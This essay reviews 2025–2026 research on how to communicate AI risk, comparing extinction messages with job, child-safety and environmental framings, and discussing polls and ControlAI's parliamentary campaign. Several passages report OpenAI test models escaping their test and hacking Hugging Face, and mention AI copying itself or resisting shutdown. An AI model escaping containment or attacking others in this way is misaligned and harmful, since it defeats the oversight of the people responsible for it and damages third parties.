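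The summary of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so they might work better in a campaign aimed at a Republican senator than the national average suggests.

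Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the result for the whole theme, while the other two averaged zero. The researchers still conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, because the messages about jobs and children did well however they were phrased. That is good evidence for the results on jobs and children, but weaker evidence that better wording couldn't improve the extinction messages.

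### Why extinction might do badly

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defensive, so they dismiss the reminder and hold more tightly to what they already believe.

Another is exponential growth bias, the habit of underestimating anything that keeps doubling. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 512-fold in three. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year would guess about 22-fold after three years, and would find a forecast of runaway AI absurd.

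The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better, and engage with it more, when they can connect it to their own lives. Any parent can imagine losing a child, so that risk is easier to relate to than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

The message test didn't examine any of these explanations, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The test's results seem to fit the self-reference effect best. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done about as badly as messages about extinction, but they did moderately well. Exponential growth bias probably affects how soon people expect the danger more than whether it troubles them, and a short message needn't mention doubling.

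The paper also has to account for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that reminded millions of people they might die. It credits the film with changing public opinion, but argues that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered bombed cities. If so, the main obstacle for extinction campaigners is that people have no experience to compare extinction with, and that obstacle should shrink as AI systems do alarming things in public.

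A good story may also make up for some of the missing experience. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study that compared several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was a hypothetical story, set in the future, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The others came from news reports. People can evidently respond to something that hasn't happened if the story has a person in it. But a death from a nerve agent is much easier to picture than the end of humanity, so the study doesn't show that a story would make a message about extinction effective.

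### Scores and signatures in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, proposed a study that would come closer to measuring what people do. It planned to test messages about different AI harms on separate groups of people, then see who would sign a petition or join a campaign. Its proposal sought $52,750 on Manifund, a website where projects seek donors, and described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act.

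In March 2026 the Lab reported a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the Lab scored each harm on an index of willingness to act.

| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores come second-hand from an essay arguing that campaigns shouldn't lead with extinction, and the essay doesn't explain how the Lab calculated them. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab set the highest-scoring harm at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, the index ranks the harms but gives little information about how far apart they are.

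Suppose the Lab measured willingness to act on a ten-point scale, and people who read nothing averaged 5. If people who read about the environment averaged 5.7 and those who read about extinction averaged 5.1, extinction would have had a seventh of the effect and would score 14. It would also score 14 if the two averages were 7.8 and 5.4. A campaigner could reasonably ignore the difference between the two messages in the first case but would be foolish to ignore it in the second. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

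More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is much better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure covers everybody in the trial, so it doesn't show which harm produced the signatures or how many people would have signed without reading anything. Because the petition was for regulation in general, it also can't show whether reading about extinction makes people more likely to support a ban.

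Other research suggests that the signatures matter more than the stated attitudes. In two large experiments, researchers used chatbots to try to change people's opinions and get them to sign petitions or give money. The chatbots raised petition signing by almost 20 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

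The Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act against a harm that was happening now, or that threatened others they felt responsible for. These are associations, so anger may not cause action; people who sign a lot of petitions may just get angry more easily. Campaigners worried about extinction could still try to use these findings. Most messages about extinction aim to frighten people, and a message about companies knowingly risking the lives of other people's children might make them angry instead.

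The British and American tests covered different themes, which may explain why their results look inconsistent. Jobs won in America, where the environment wasn't tested, but came well behind the environment in Britain. The British trial covered relationships without singling out children, a theme that did very well in America. News can also affect results. While the British trial was running, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was in the headlines for producing sexualised images of real people, and anger about child safety surged in the participants' written answers.

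### The greatest threat and the strongest motive

Social Change Lab, by contrast, found that autonomous weapons, which can attack without meaningful human control, were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter on opposition to AI, *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), described the same finding and inferred that weapons were the risk most likely to prompt protests.

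Environmental harm came first on the Lab's index of willingness to act, so autonomous weapons either scored lower or weren't on it. People can fear autonomous weapons most and still be more willing to act on AI's use of water and electricity, perhaps because they don't know whom to petition about weapons. A campaign that picks its theme from a list of people's worries may therefore pick one they won't act on.

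This distinction also limits the tests as evidence against extinction messages. People who score low on willingness to act may accept the danger but see nothing useful to do about it, like the parliamentarian who interrupted ControlAI's briefing to ask how to help. In that case, campaigners could keep the message and add a specific request. Neither the American survey nor the British trial is known to have tested an extinction message with and without such a request.

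### From company heads to a real hack

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives the best clue about what a warning of catastrophe needs. The firm held one round of tests on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August. It expected speakers to gain credibility by talking about people's current concerns, making their warnings about catastrophe easier to believe.

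The first round was disappointing. To show that catastrophe was plausible, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details emerged about how OpenAI test models had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story.

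Most participants hadn't heard about the breach, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real.

Advocates of a broad message can welcome the final script. But the firm had planned from the start to open with present concerns, and in the first round that wasn't enough to make catastrophe seem plausible. In August it added better evidence about the loss of control, which a campaigner who speaks only of extinction could also use.

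But the comparison between rounds is weak. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, who paid for the work or how large the effect was, and focus groups are usually small. The second round used a revised script in different weeks, and no control group heard that script without the breach. The firm had also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't accept about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which did much better. It had added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

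That admission may have helped. Participants in August brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* raises the concern that such films make an AI takeover seem like a story about supervillains. In these groups, the films and episodes gave people something familiar to compare the breach with, and the comparison doesn't seem to have made people take the breach less seriously.

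The failure of the appeal to company heads is awkward for campaigns that rely on the 2023 extinction statement, whose best-known signatories include Altman and Amodei. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 42% of people thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. People who distrust a company may also distrust its warnings. A British parliamentarian may react differently from an American conservative, though. Many scientists who don't sell AI also signed the statement, and the July script apparently didn't use them.

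The breach shows that a system can get out of a test and attack someone, which is close to what people who fear misalignment have predicted. But a listener could also conclude that OpenAI was careless and needs better security. To make the case for extinction risk, a campaign would still have to argue that a far more capable system would escape for good and have a reason to kill people.

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

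After the warnings, Engagious presented six measures. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. Companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres. In the first round, people supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

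If that holds among voters generally, a campaign for these six measures doesn't need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction, and could spend its time on the details of the law instead. This is one of the strongest points in favour of a broad message, but it applies only to rules as moderate as these. None of the six would ban building superintelligence, so the finding can't help a campaign for such a ban.

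The finding is also about support, which takes little effort to express in a focus group. Two people might both approve of a kill switch, but the one who fears for her life might be much more likely to phone her senator about it. Neither the dials nor the discussion afterwards could measure that difference.

Conservative participants distrusted "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted particular rules. Some liberals doubted that rules would work, because companies might flout them or officials might enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared that China would carry on if America restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement is closer to what MIRI wants than any of the six measures, though it might restrain AI without stopping its development.

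The firm also tested an opposing script, which promised miracles in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe much of it. Real opponents would probably argue that regulation helps China, which already worried some of the conservatives, so the safety message may have been tested against a weaker argument than it would face in a real campaign.

### How an explanation of one risk can hinder another

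The largest of these message tests, reported in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), had a control group, which the dial tests lacked. The report covers research with 8,255 people in the United States, 7,867 of whom took part in three survey experiments. They either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. The messages were all about how AI works and the bias in it, so the study can't show whether bias moves people more than jobs or extinction do. The surveys also ran between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was either unreleased or new.

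One of FrameWorks Institute's smaller studies does matter for campaigns about several risks. Researchers gave each of 250 people one of five definitions of AI, all of which described it as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. All five improved people's understanding, as the researchers measured it. The two most effective definitions also made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious, and one of those two explicitly stated that AI has no awareness.

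This definition helps a campaign about biased software, because people who understand that AI learns from data can see why prejudiced data gives prejudiced results. It would be less useful at the start of a speech about superintelligence, because a listener who has just learned that AI finds patterns may struggle to imagine it copying itself or resisting shutdown. It would be even less useful to a campaign about AI welfare, because it suggests that AI has no welfare to protect.

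Nobody in the study went on to hear about extinction or AI welfare, so this is a guess. If it is right, a message about one risk can weaken a message about another by leaving people with an unhelpful idea of what AI is, even when the two risks don't compete for attention. A campaign that covers both bias and extinction would benefit from a definition of AI that suits both, such as that engineers train AI systems on data and can't fully predict what they will do.

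### Ranking risks and combining them

Suppose 12% of people would sign a petition after a message about jobs, and 6% after a message about extinction. The jobs message would rank first in a message test, but a campaigner would still want to know how many people would sign after hearing both.

| How people respond to both messages | Share who sign |
|---|---|
| Everyone moved by extinction is also moved by jobs | 12% |
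| The two messages move entirely different people | 18% |
| People judge the two messages by their average strength | About 9% |

The jobs message beats the extinction message in all three cases, so we can't tell from the ranking which case we are in. The extra message adds no signatures in the first case, increases them by half in the second, and reduces them by a quarter in the third. Respondents to the American survey saw four messages at once, but they were asked to choose between them, never to react to all four together.

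Seismic and its partners could distinguish the first two cases using the answers they already have. Each respondent made 30 choices, enough to give a rough picture of that person's preferences, so the researchers could count how many people put extinction near the top and jobs near the bottom. Market researchers do something similar when choosing a few ice cream flavours for a shop, because the two most popular flavours may appeal to the same customers. The third case needs a new experiment because it depends on how people react when they hear both.

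Seismic's wider research gives some reason to think that combining risks would help with particular audiences. It divided people in the five countries into 20 groups by their attitudes, then picked out those who were worried about AI and likely to act. One group, which it calls World Guardians and estimates at 31.2 million people, votes often, signs petitions and worries about climate change. Its members tend to see existential risk from AI as adding to dangers they already recognise, such as war. A message that connected extinction to autonomous weapons might suit them better than one about extinction alone, but the researchers haven't tested that.

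### Leading up to catastrophe

A campaigner can also present the risks in an order where each prepares the listener for the next. This is a compromise between naming one risk and listing many, because the campaigner can begin with jobs and still spend most of the time on the loss of control. Engagious recommends a sequence that ends with the six measures.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes a shorter route that needn't mention catastrophe to the public. Campaigners would start with a harm, such as a suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and go straight to calling for rules that would also help against extinction. These include safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Whether the rules ended up broad enough to cover catastrophe would depend on campaigners and policymakers.

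If people support such rules regardless of catastrophe, as the dial tests suggest, the shorter route looks like the better way to get them. The longer route makes more sense for a campaign that will later ask for a ban, because some people will already know why a ban might be necessary.

A message that starts with familiar risks and builds to extinction can lose its audience before it gets there. Focus groups don't show this because participants have agreed to stay until the end, whereas someone watching a video on her phone can leave after ten seconds. If 1,000 people start a video about job losses and 300 are still watching when it turns to catastrophe, the other 700 have heard only about jobs. Similarly, a journalist may quote only the opening of a speech. A campaign can guard against this by mentioning extinction briefly at the start and explaining it later, although that loses some of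 the benefit of starting with something familiar.

### Signatures for which law?

A message that gets people to act may not get them to demand the law the campaigner wants. Environmental harm ranked highest on the British index, and people in America are already acting on it. By early 2026, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network, their anger over data centres had led local authorities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey to refuse planning permission. It had also led the governor of Illinois to announce a two-year suspension of tax incentives for new data centres, and most of the big technology companies to pledge to cover the extra energy costs.

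None of this requires anyone to test a model or report an escape. The pledge on energy costs may make data centres easier to build, because it addresses the neighbours' complaint about their bills. Someone who fears extinction might still welcome the refusals, since large AI systems need a lot of computing power and every delay could slow their development a little. But a company that loses a site in Pennsylvania can look for another elsewhere. Bernie Sanders's proposed bill to pause data centre construction would go further, and is perhaps the clearest case of an environmental campaign asking for something that many people worried about extinction also want.

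Harm to children is a more promising subject for moving people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit, and became noticeable only in late August 2025, when the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian was in the news. Searches are a crude measure of interest, and they don't show what kind of regulation people had in mind.

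The paper admits that a campaign about children could win only age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving any official the power to inspect a powerful model. It could also provoke companies into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. The paper therefore says campaigners must deliberately tie each harm to broader rules. A petition then has to name the rule as well as the harm. A minister could respond to a petition to "protect children from AI" with just an age check, which would not satisfy a petition for independent safety tests before release.

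Campaigners also need to know which rules their supporters would insist on. Engagious put a kill switch and a greater say over data centres on the same list, and its participants supported both. It didn't ask which they would choose if a legislature offered only one.

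## Polls on belief, worry and political priority

When pollsters make voters choose between AI and other political issues, few choose AI, even among those who think it will probably wipe out humanity. The Argument, a political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those surveyed thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

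### Belief that doesn't become a priority

The rest of the picture follows by subtraction.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two political priorities, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding in the published figures could widen or erase that gap, but that belief clearly made little difference to people's priorities. If a campaign doubled the number of voters who think extinction likely, and both rates stayed the same, the share putting AI in their top two would rise from 6% to about 6.5%.

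The rates might change, because someone who has read a book about superintelligence probably holds the belief more firmly than someone who ticks "likely" in a survey. Still, around two-thirds of the voters who did prioritise AI didn't think extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons.

Jain's headline goes too far in saying that the 25% "don't care". A voter who picks the cost of living and health care may still worry about AI, and may also support new laws on it. Engagious found support for six safety rules even among people who weren't worried about catastrophe.

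Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, think the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. The poll gives this some support, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain drew a comparison with abortion, where voters disliked the idea of overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights across America, but polls showed little of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to give AI similar political weight.

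Voters may also rank issues partly by what they expect politicians to do about them. Someone who expects extinction but has never heard a candidate offer to prevent it has little reason to vote on it. If that is the explanation, making a demand well known matters more for campaigners than convincing more people to expect extinction.

In June 2025, people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland rated AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

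### Why some people rejected the 2023 sentence

More people call extinction a priority when a pollster suggests it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that in 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and 26% disagreed. The 59% is about twice the share who called extinction likely in 2026, but this doesn't show that belief has fallen. People can want a government to guard against something they consider unlikely, such as a fire in their home.

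Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed, or a little over 300 people, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
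| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for instance because it isn't sentient | 5% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | 1% |

Only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed with the statement and wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction. Others may have doubted it without writing it down, including some who agreed with the statement. The most common complaint was about AI's priority relative to other risks. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others preferred to put climate change first. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people said that something else mattered more, compared with 28% of older people.

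The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war seems to have lowered agreement with the sentence, but Rethink Priorities cautions that it may not have made anyone less worried about AI. Someone can want action on AI while denying that it is as bad as nuclear war.

The "not yet" answers have aged worst. One respondent said Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Many thought current systems were too weak to worry about, but didn't explain why nobody should prepare for stronger ones. Better AI should weaken that objection. It would do much less to persuade someone who agrees that AI is dangerous but gives climate change higher priority.

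No later national poll appears to have repeated the question. The closest is a survey at a Harvard University event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 96% of 89 participants agreed with a similar statement about making AI risk a priority. After the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if development continued unimpeded, was 70%. Because the participants chose to attend a talk about human extinction, their answers can't establish whether the national figure is still 59%.

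### Sixteen worries on one scale

Comparing worries across polls is risky because polls differ in wording and sample. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. avoided this problem by reporting how the same 403 Americans rated 16 worries in October 2025. The study was for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions. Participants saw the worries one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), with 2 meaning "somewhat concerned".

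| Worry | Rank out of 16 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for authoritarian control | 3 | Above 2 |
| Loss of jobs | 4 | Above 2 |
| Concentration of power | 5 | Above 2 |
| Handing more and more control to AI | 7 | Above 2 |
| Inequality | 11 | Above 2 |
| Superintelligence | 13 | Above 2 |
| Suffering of AI systems | 16 | Below 2 |

Misinformation was the top worry, followed by scams. These two and authoritarian control ranked clearly above almost all the others, and AI suffering ranked clearly below. The 12 worries in between were close together, and many adjacent ones were too close to rank reliably. The study is therefore good evidence that people worry less about superintelligence than about deepfakes, but weaker evidence that they worry less about it than about losing jobs.

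Wording probably explains some of the ranking. The items on superintelligence and on handing control to AI are both about humans losing control of the future, yet they ranked six places apart. The item on handing over control described AI making more and more of society's decisions, which people can already see happening, while superintelligence was described as a "hypothetical scenario". Neither item was about extinction alone, so the study doesn't show exactly where extinction would have ranked.

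Power concentration did well in every description Travis M. gave of it that was about control rather than money. That is encouraging for campaigners who want to add it to a warning about extinction. Conservatives were slightly less worried than progressives about inequality and bias, but political views made no meaningful difference to the other 14 worries.

AI suffering was the only worry with an average rating below "somewhat concerned". Travis M. suggests that people may find it improbable, or may not think a machine's suffering matters. He also points out that prominent people often talk about superintelligence, while hardly any public figures talk about AI suffering. The study may have lowered the rating slightly, because half the participants read a longer description that began with the statement that AIs, as far as we know, are not conscious. Even so, AI welfare seems unlikely to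 attract many Americans to a campaign at the moment. The low rating doesn't show that mentioning AI suffering would make people take extinction less seriously, because the study didn't present the two as parts of one argument.

People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others too. Every pair of worries was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is roughly what multi-risk campaigners would hope for, although some of the correlation may come from people who give high scores to everything.

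The longer descriptions raised concern by an average of only 0.14 points, which Travis M. couldn't distinguish from zero, even though the one for superintelligence ended with "the end of all life on earth". Participants' opinions may already have been settled, since three-quarters claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. That is also a reason not to treat the 403 participants, who came from an online recruitment platform, as representative of Americans.

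### Catastrophes with a weapon in them

British people seem more worried about catastrophe when the question names a particular weapon. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, asked about 14 effects of AI in a December 2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 adults.

| Effect of AI | Extremely concerned | Extremely or very concerned | Not concerned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening children's safety | 34% | 58% | 6% |
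| Taking control of nuclear weapons | 32% | 53% | 13% |
| Creating bioweapons | 30% | 52% | 9% |
| Replacing low-paid jobs | 29% | 55% | 9% |
| Replacing high-paid jobs | 11% | 26% | 27% |

Fake photographs and videos came first here too, with 51% extremely concerned. AI taking control of nuclear weapons, which was about the closest risk on the list to extinction, concerned roughly as many people as the loss of low-paid jobs. Which of the two ranks higher depends on whether you count only the most worried people or include the next group. More people dismissed the nuclear risk entirely than dismissed the job losses.

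Stone also asked how likely people thought these things were. They expected AI to reduce privacy, replace low-paid jobs and manipulate financial markets. They feared the nuclear and biological dangers but thought them much less likely. This could be one reason worry doesn't turn into political priority, because a voter can be very afraid of something and still vote on the assumption that it won't happen.

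The survey also shows that most people understand power concentration as a matter of money and influence. Asked who would benefit most from AI, 68% chose the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% chose working people and the middle class. A woman in one of Stone's focus groups said, "Not us. Just the billionaires." People with this complaint may never have considered that a few people with obedient AI could seize a government, so a campaigner who says "power concentration" to them should expect them to think of billionaires.

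### An economy that already seems rigged

Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for their effect on support for Democrats, argues that American voters make a similar connection, seeing AI and the cost of living as one threat. In its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 64% of respondents said that things in America are rigged for the elite.

In a March 2026 poll of 6,594 Americans, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, 77% that whole industries would vanish faster than new ones appeared, and 72% that AI would drive down wages for people like them. Fewer, 56%, were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year.

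That last figure is four points higher than the 52% who were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the narrower worry should not be more common than the wider one. Mentioning AI seems to have brought a particular danger to mind and led a few more people to say they were concerned. The effect is small, but it applies to every poll that asks people whether AI worries them.

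The economic framing leads voters to favour particular remedies. When the firm asked how the government should protect people whose jobs AI eliminates, 54% wanted it to create good jobs and 17% wanted direct payments. Payments were unpopular with both Harris voters (21%) and Trump voters (13%), so a basic income might also put off people outside the populist right. Jain's colleague Jerusalem Demsas adds that support for a basic income means little until someone says whether it is $15,000 or $50,000.

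Blue Rose Research also compared more than 1,000 short political videos and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example video promises that people will get a new job and health care and keep their home, at the expense of the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. The video doesn't mention testing AI systems or limiting them, and it says AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which is far beyond most forecasts. It might be useful to a Democrat running for Congress, but it would be a considerable risk for a campaign that needs Republican votes for a law on superintelligence.

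Polls by more than one firm have found pessimism about jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expect more. Among AI experts, 39% expect fewer jobs and 19% expect more.

### Three headlines from the same answers

A pollster can also change a result after the interviews by choosing which answers to combine. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 Americans were concerned about this in the summer of 2025. That total includes 27% who were "somewhat" concerned. Without them it falls to 58%, and only 31% were "extremely" concerned. A campaigner and a sceptic could each quote the survey accurately and give their readers opposite impressions.

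Answers to questions that sound almost identical can differ as much. When Blue Rose Research asked Americans about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, but when it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Perhaps people expect the technology to improve and society to get worse because of it, or perhaps the first question made it easier to avoid choosing.

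The answer options also affect a poll's results. Stone found that 85% of British people wanted strong laws on AI, but respondents had only two choices. One said that voluntary guidelines aren't enough, and the other said that we should trust companies and that government "shouldn't stand in the way with more rules". Anyone who wanted modest rules had to pick the first. The result is convincing evidence that people don't want companies left alone, but it doesn't show which laws they want, since some people would count a requirement to label chatbots as a strong law, and some would count MIRI's proposed ban as one.

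Organisations that pay for polls choose what to ask, and they usually have a reason for asking. Blue Rose Research wants to know how Democrats can win. Stone says that philanthropists funded his survey and had no say in what it examined, but he also wrote the report to help politicians build a majority for decisions on AI. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that promotes what it considers good corporate behaviour, reports that most Americans expect AI to be a net positive for society within five years. These motives don't make the figures false, but a list of published results isn't a fair sample of what people think, because it covers only the questions that pollsters chose to ask.

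Another poll by Just Capital asked supporters of a pause in AI development which concern they most wanted it to address. Data privacy and security came first (21%), followed by a category combining safety, losing control and AI causing harm (20%), and then accuracy (16%). The second category covers more than extinction, since it also includes harms such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. Support for a pause is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear extinction.

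### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

Some advocates of a broad message say that extinction warnings are failing even to keep the public worried. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* states that, according to the Seismic Foundation, public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If true, this would be strong evidence against campaigning on extinction, since extinction campaigners were unusually prominent in those years.

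The essay credits the figures to a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, but doesn't quote the question or identify an earlier survey. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes a survey of that size, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* dates the interviews to June 2025. One round of interviews can't show a change over two years. That would require another round from about 2023, with the same question, countries and rule for who counts as concerned.

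*From Catastrophic to Concrete* was published months after that survey, and two of its four authors work at Seismic. It argues against leading with extinction, so a collapse in concern would have helped its case, but it describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. The evidence for this isn't very strong either, because the paper cites a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's five-country survey from 2025, which covered different populations.

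A change in the cut-off alone could produce much of the supposed fall. In Verasight's survey, 58% of respondents were "very or extremely" concerned, but only 31% were "extremely" concerned. A different cut-off may not explain the fall here, but until both questions are available, campaigners shouldn't use it as evidence that the public has stopped worrying about losing control.

### Before and after the July hack

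OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its test models had escaped and hacked another company was a good opportunity to test whether events change opinion, but no pollster seems to have published results for the same question about AI's political importance from just before and just after it. The Argument could still run a similar test by repeating its survey. With another 3,000 voters, it would probably detect a rise from 6% to 8% in the share who put AI in their top two.

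People were already worried about losing control of AI before July. In June, GZERO Media (2026) described a poll by the research firm Public First, conducted in several countries, in which losing control of advanced systems was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described AI that "takes control". A poll from August with the same result would be poor evidence that the hack had frightened anyone, and most participants in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard about it.

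Surveys that repeat a question every year do show some movement. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But trust differs from salience, and an annual question can't show which month's news caused the change.

The best evidence about salience comes from Blue Rose Research. Months before the hack, it reported that AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year. If the firm kept its question and list of issues the same, wording can't explain the rise. Real-world developments must have caused it, perhaps AI at work, data centres, children's use of chatbots, or simply three years of headlines.

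Wording has produced larger measured differences than events have. The balance of optimists over pessimists differed by 24 points between the firm's two questions, while trust in business moved by four points over a year in Gallup's polling. But this comparison understates the importance of events, because wording can greatly change survey answers without affecting anyone's vote. AI's gradual rise up the list of issues is smaller and less certain, but it is the kind of change a politician would notice.

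### Data centres in the November election

AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, both nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having one in their own community. In the states CBS examined, majorities in cities, suburbs and the countryside alike opposed one.

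More than half of voters called AI a major factor and 6% put it in their top two issues, but these figures come from different questions. Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and roughly nine in ten did so for government corruption and for the cost of living. When voters had to pick one most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Among people voting Republican, immigration came second.

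Data centres may not have changed many votes either. CBS News says the opposition benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed data centres voted for them. But most Republicans also opposed data centres, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The president's approval rating was 38%, so Democrats had plenty of other ways to win voters. To show that the issue changed votes, a pollster would have to find people who disliked data centres and switched parties because of it, or compare similar districts where only some of the candidates campaigned on it.

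Opposition to data centres was also strong well before the July hack. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them. CBS polling earlier in the year found that the dislike came from concerns about the environment and local resources, although more people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it.

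Opposition to data centres has some connection to wider fears about AI. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and CBS News found that these voters opposed local data centres, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. But "harm" could mean anything from a higher electricity bill to human extinction, and the published results don't separate these concerns. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa the governorship of Texas after making data centres a central part of their campaigns. They can reasonably claim that their voters want a say over where companies build data centres, but not that those voters asked for any limit on the AI that runs in them.

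## What lawmakers and governments did with narrow and broad messages

Parliamentarians can act on AI even if few voters rank it as their top issue, and ControlAI's British campaign relies on this. Its briefings on extinction are the closest thing to a trial of a single-risk message on politicians, but nobody briefed a similar group of parliamentarians about several risks at once and counted how many signed.

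### 125 signatures

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. That was slow, so she also wrote to strangers and kept writing until they replied, and some thanked her for persisting. A full briefing takes 45 minutes, and by mid-May 2025 she had briefed over 70 people. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

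One in three of those 70 agreed to back the campaign in public, although ControlAI had heard at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. The total then grew quickly, reaching 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. This is the most recent exact figure, since ControlAI's website gives only "over 100". About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If that rate holds for all 160 meetings, roughly 78 signatures followed a meeting, and the other 47 or so came in other ways, such as by email.

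The success rate rose from a third to nearly half, for several possible reasons. The pitch may have improved, because García Martínez kept about 80% of it constant, experimented with the rest, and noticed when parliamentarians wrote something down. A statement is also safer to sign with a hundred colleagues' names on it than with ten. Meanwhile, AI was improving and getting more attention. The figures can't separate these causes, and the two people who compiled them disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

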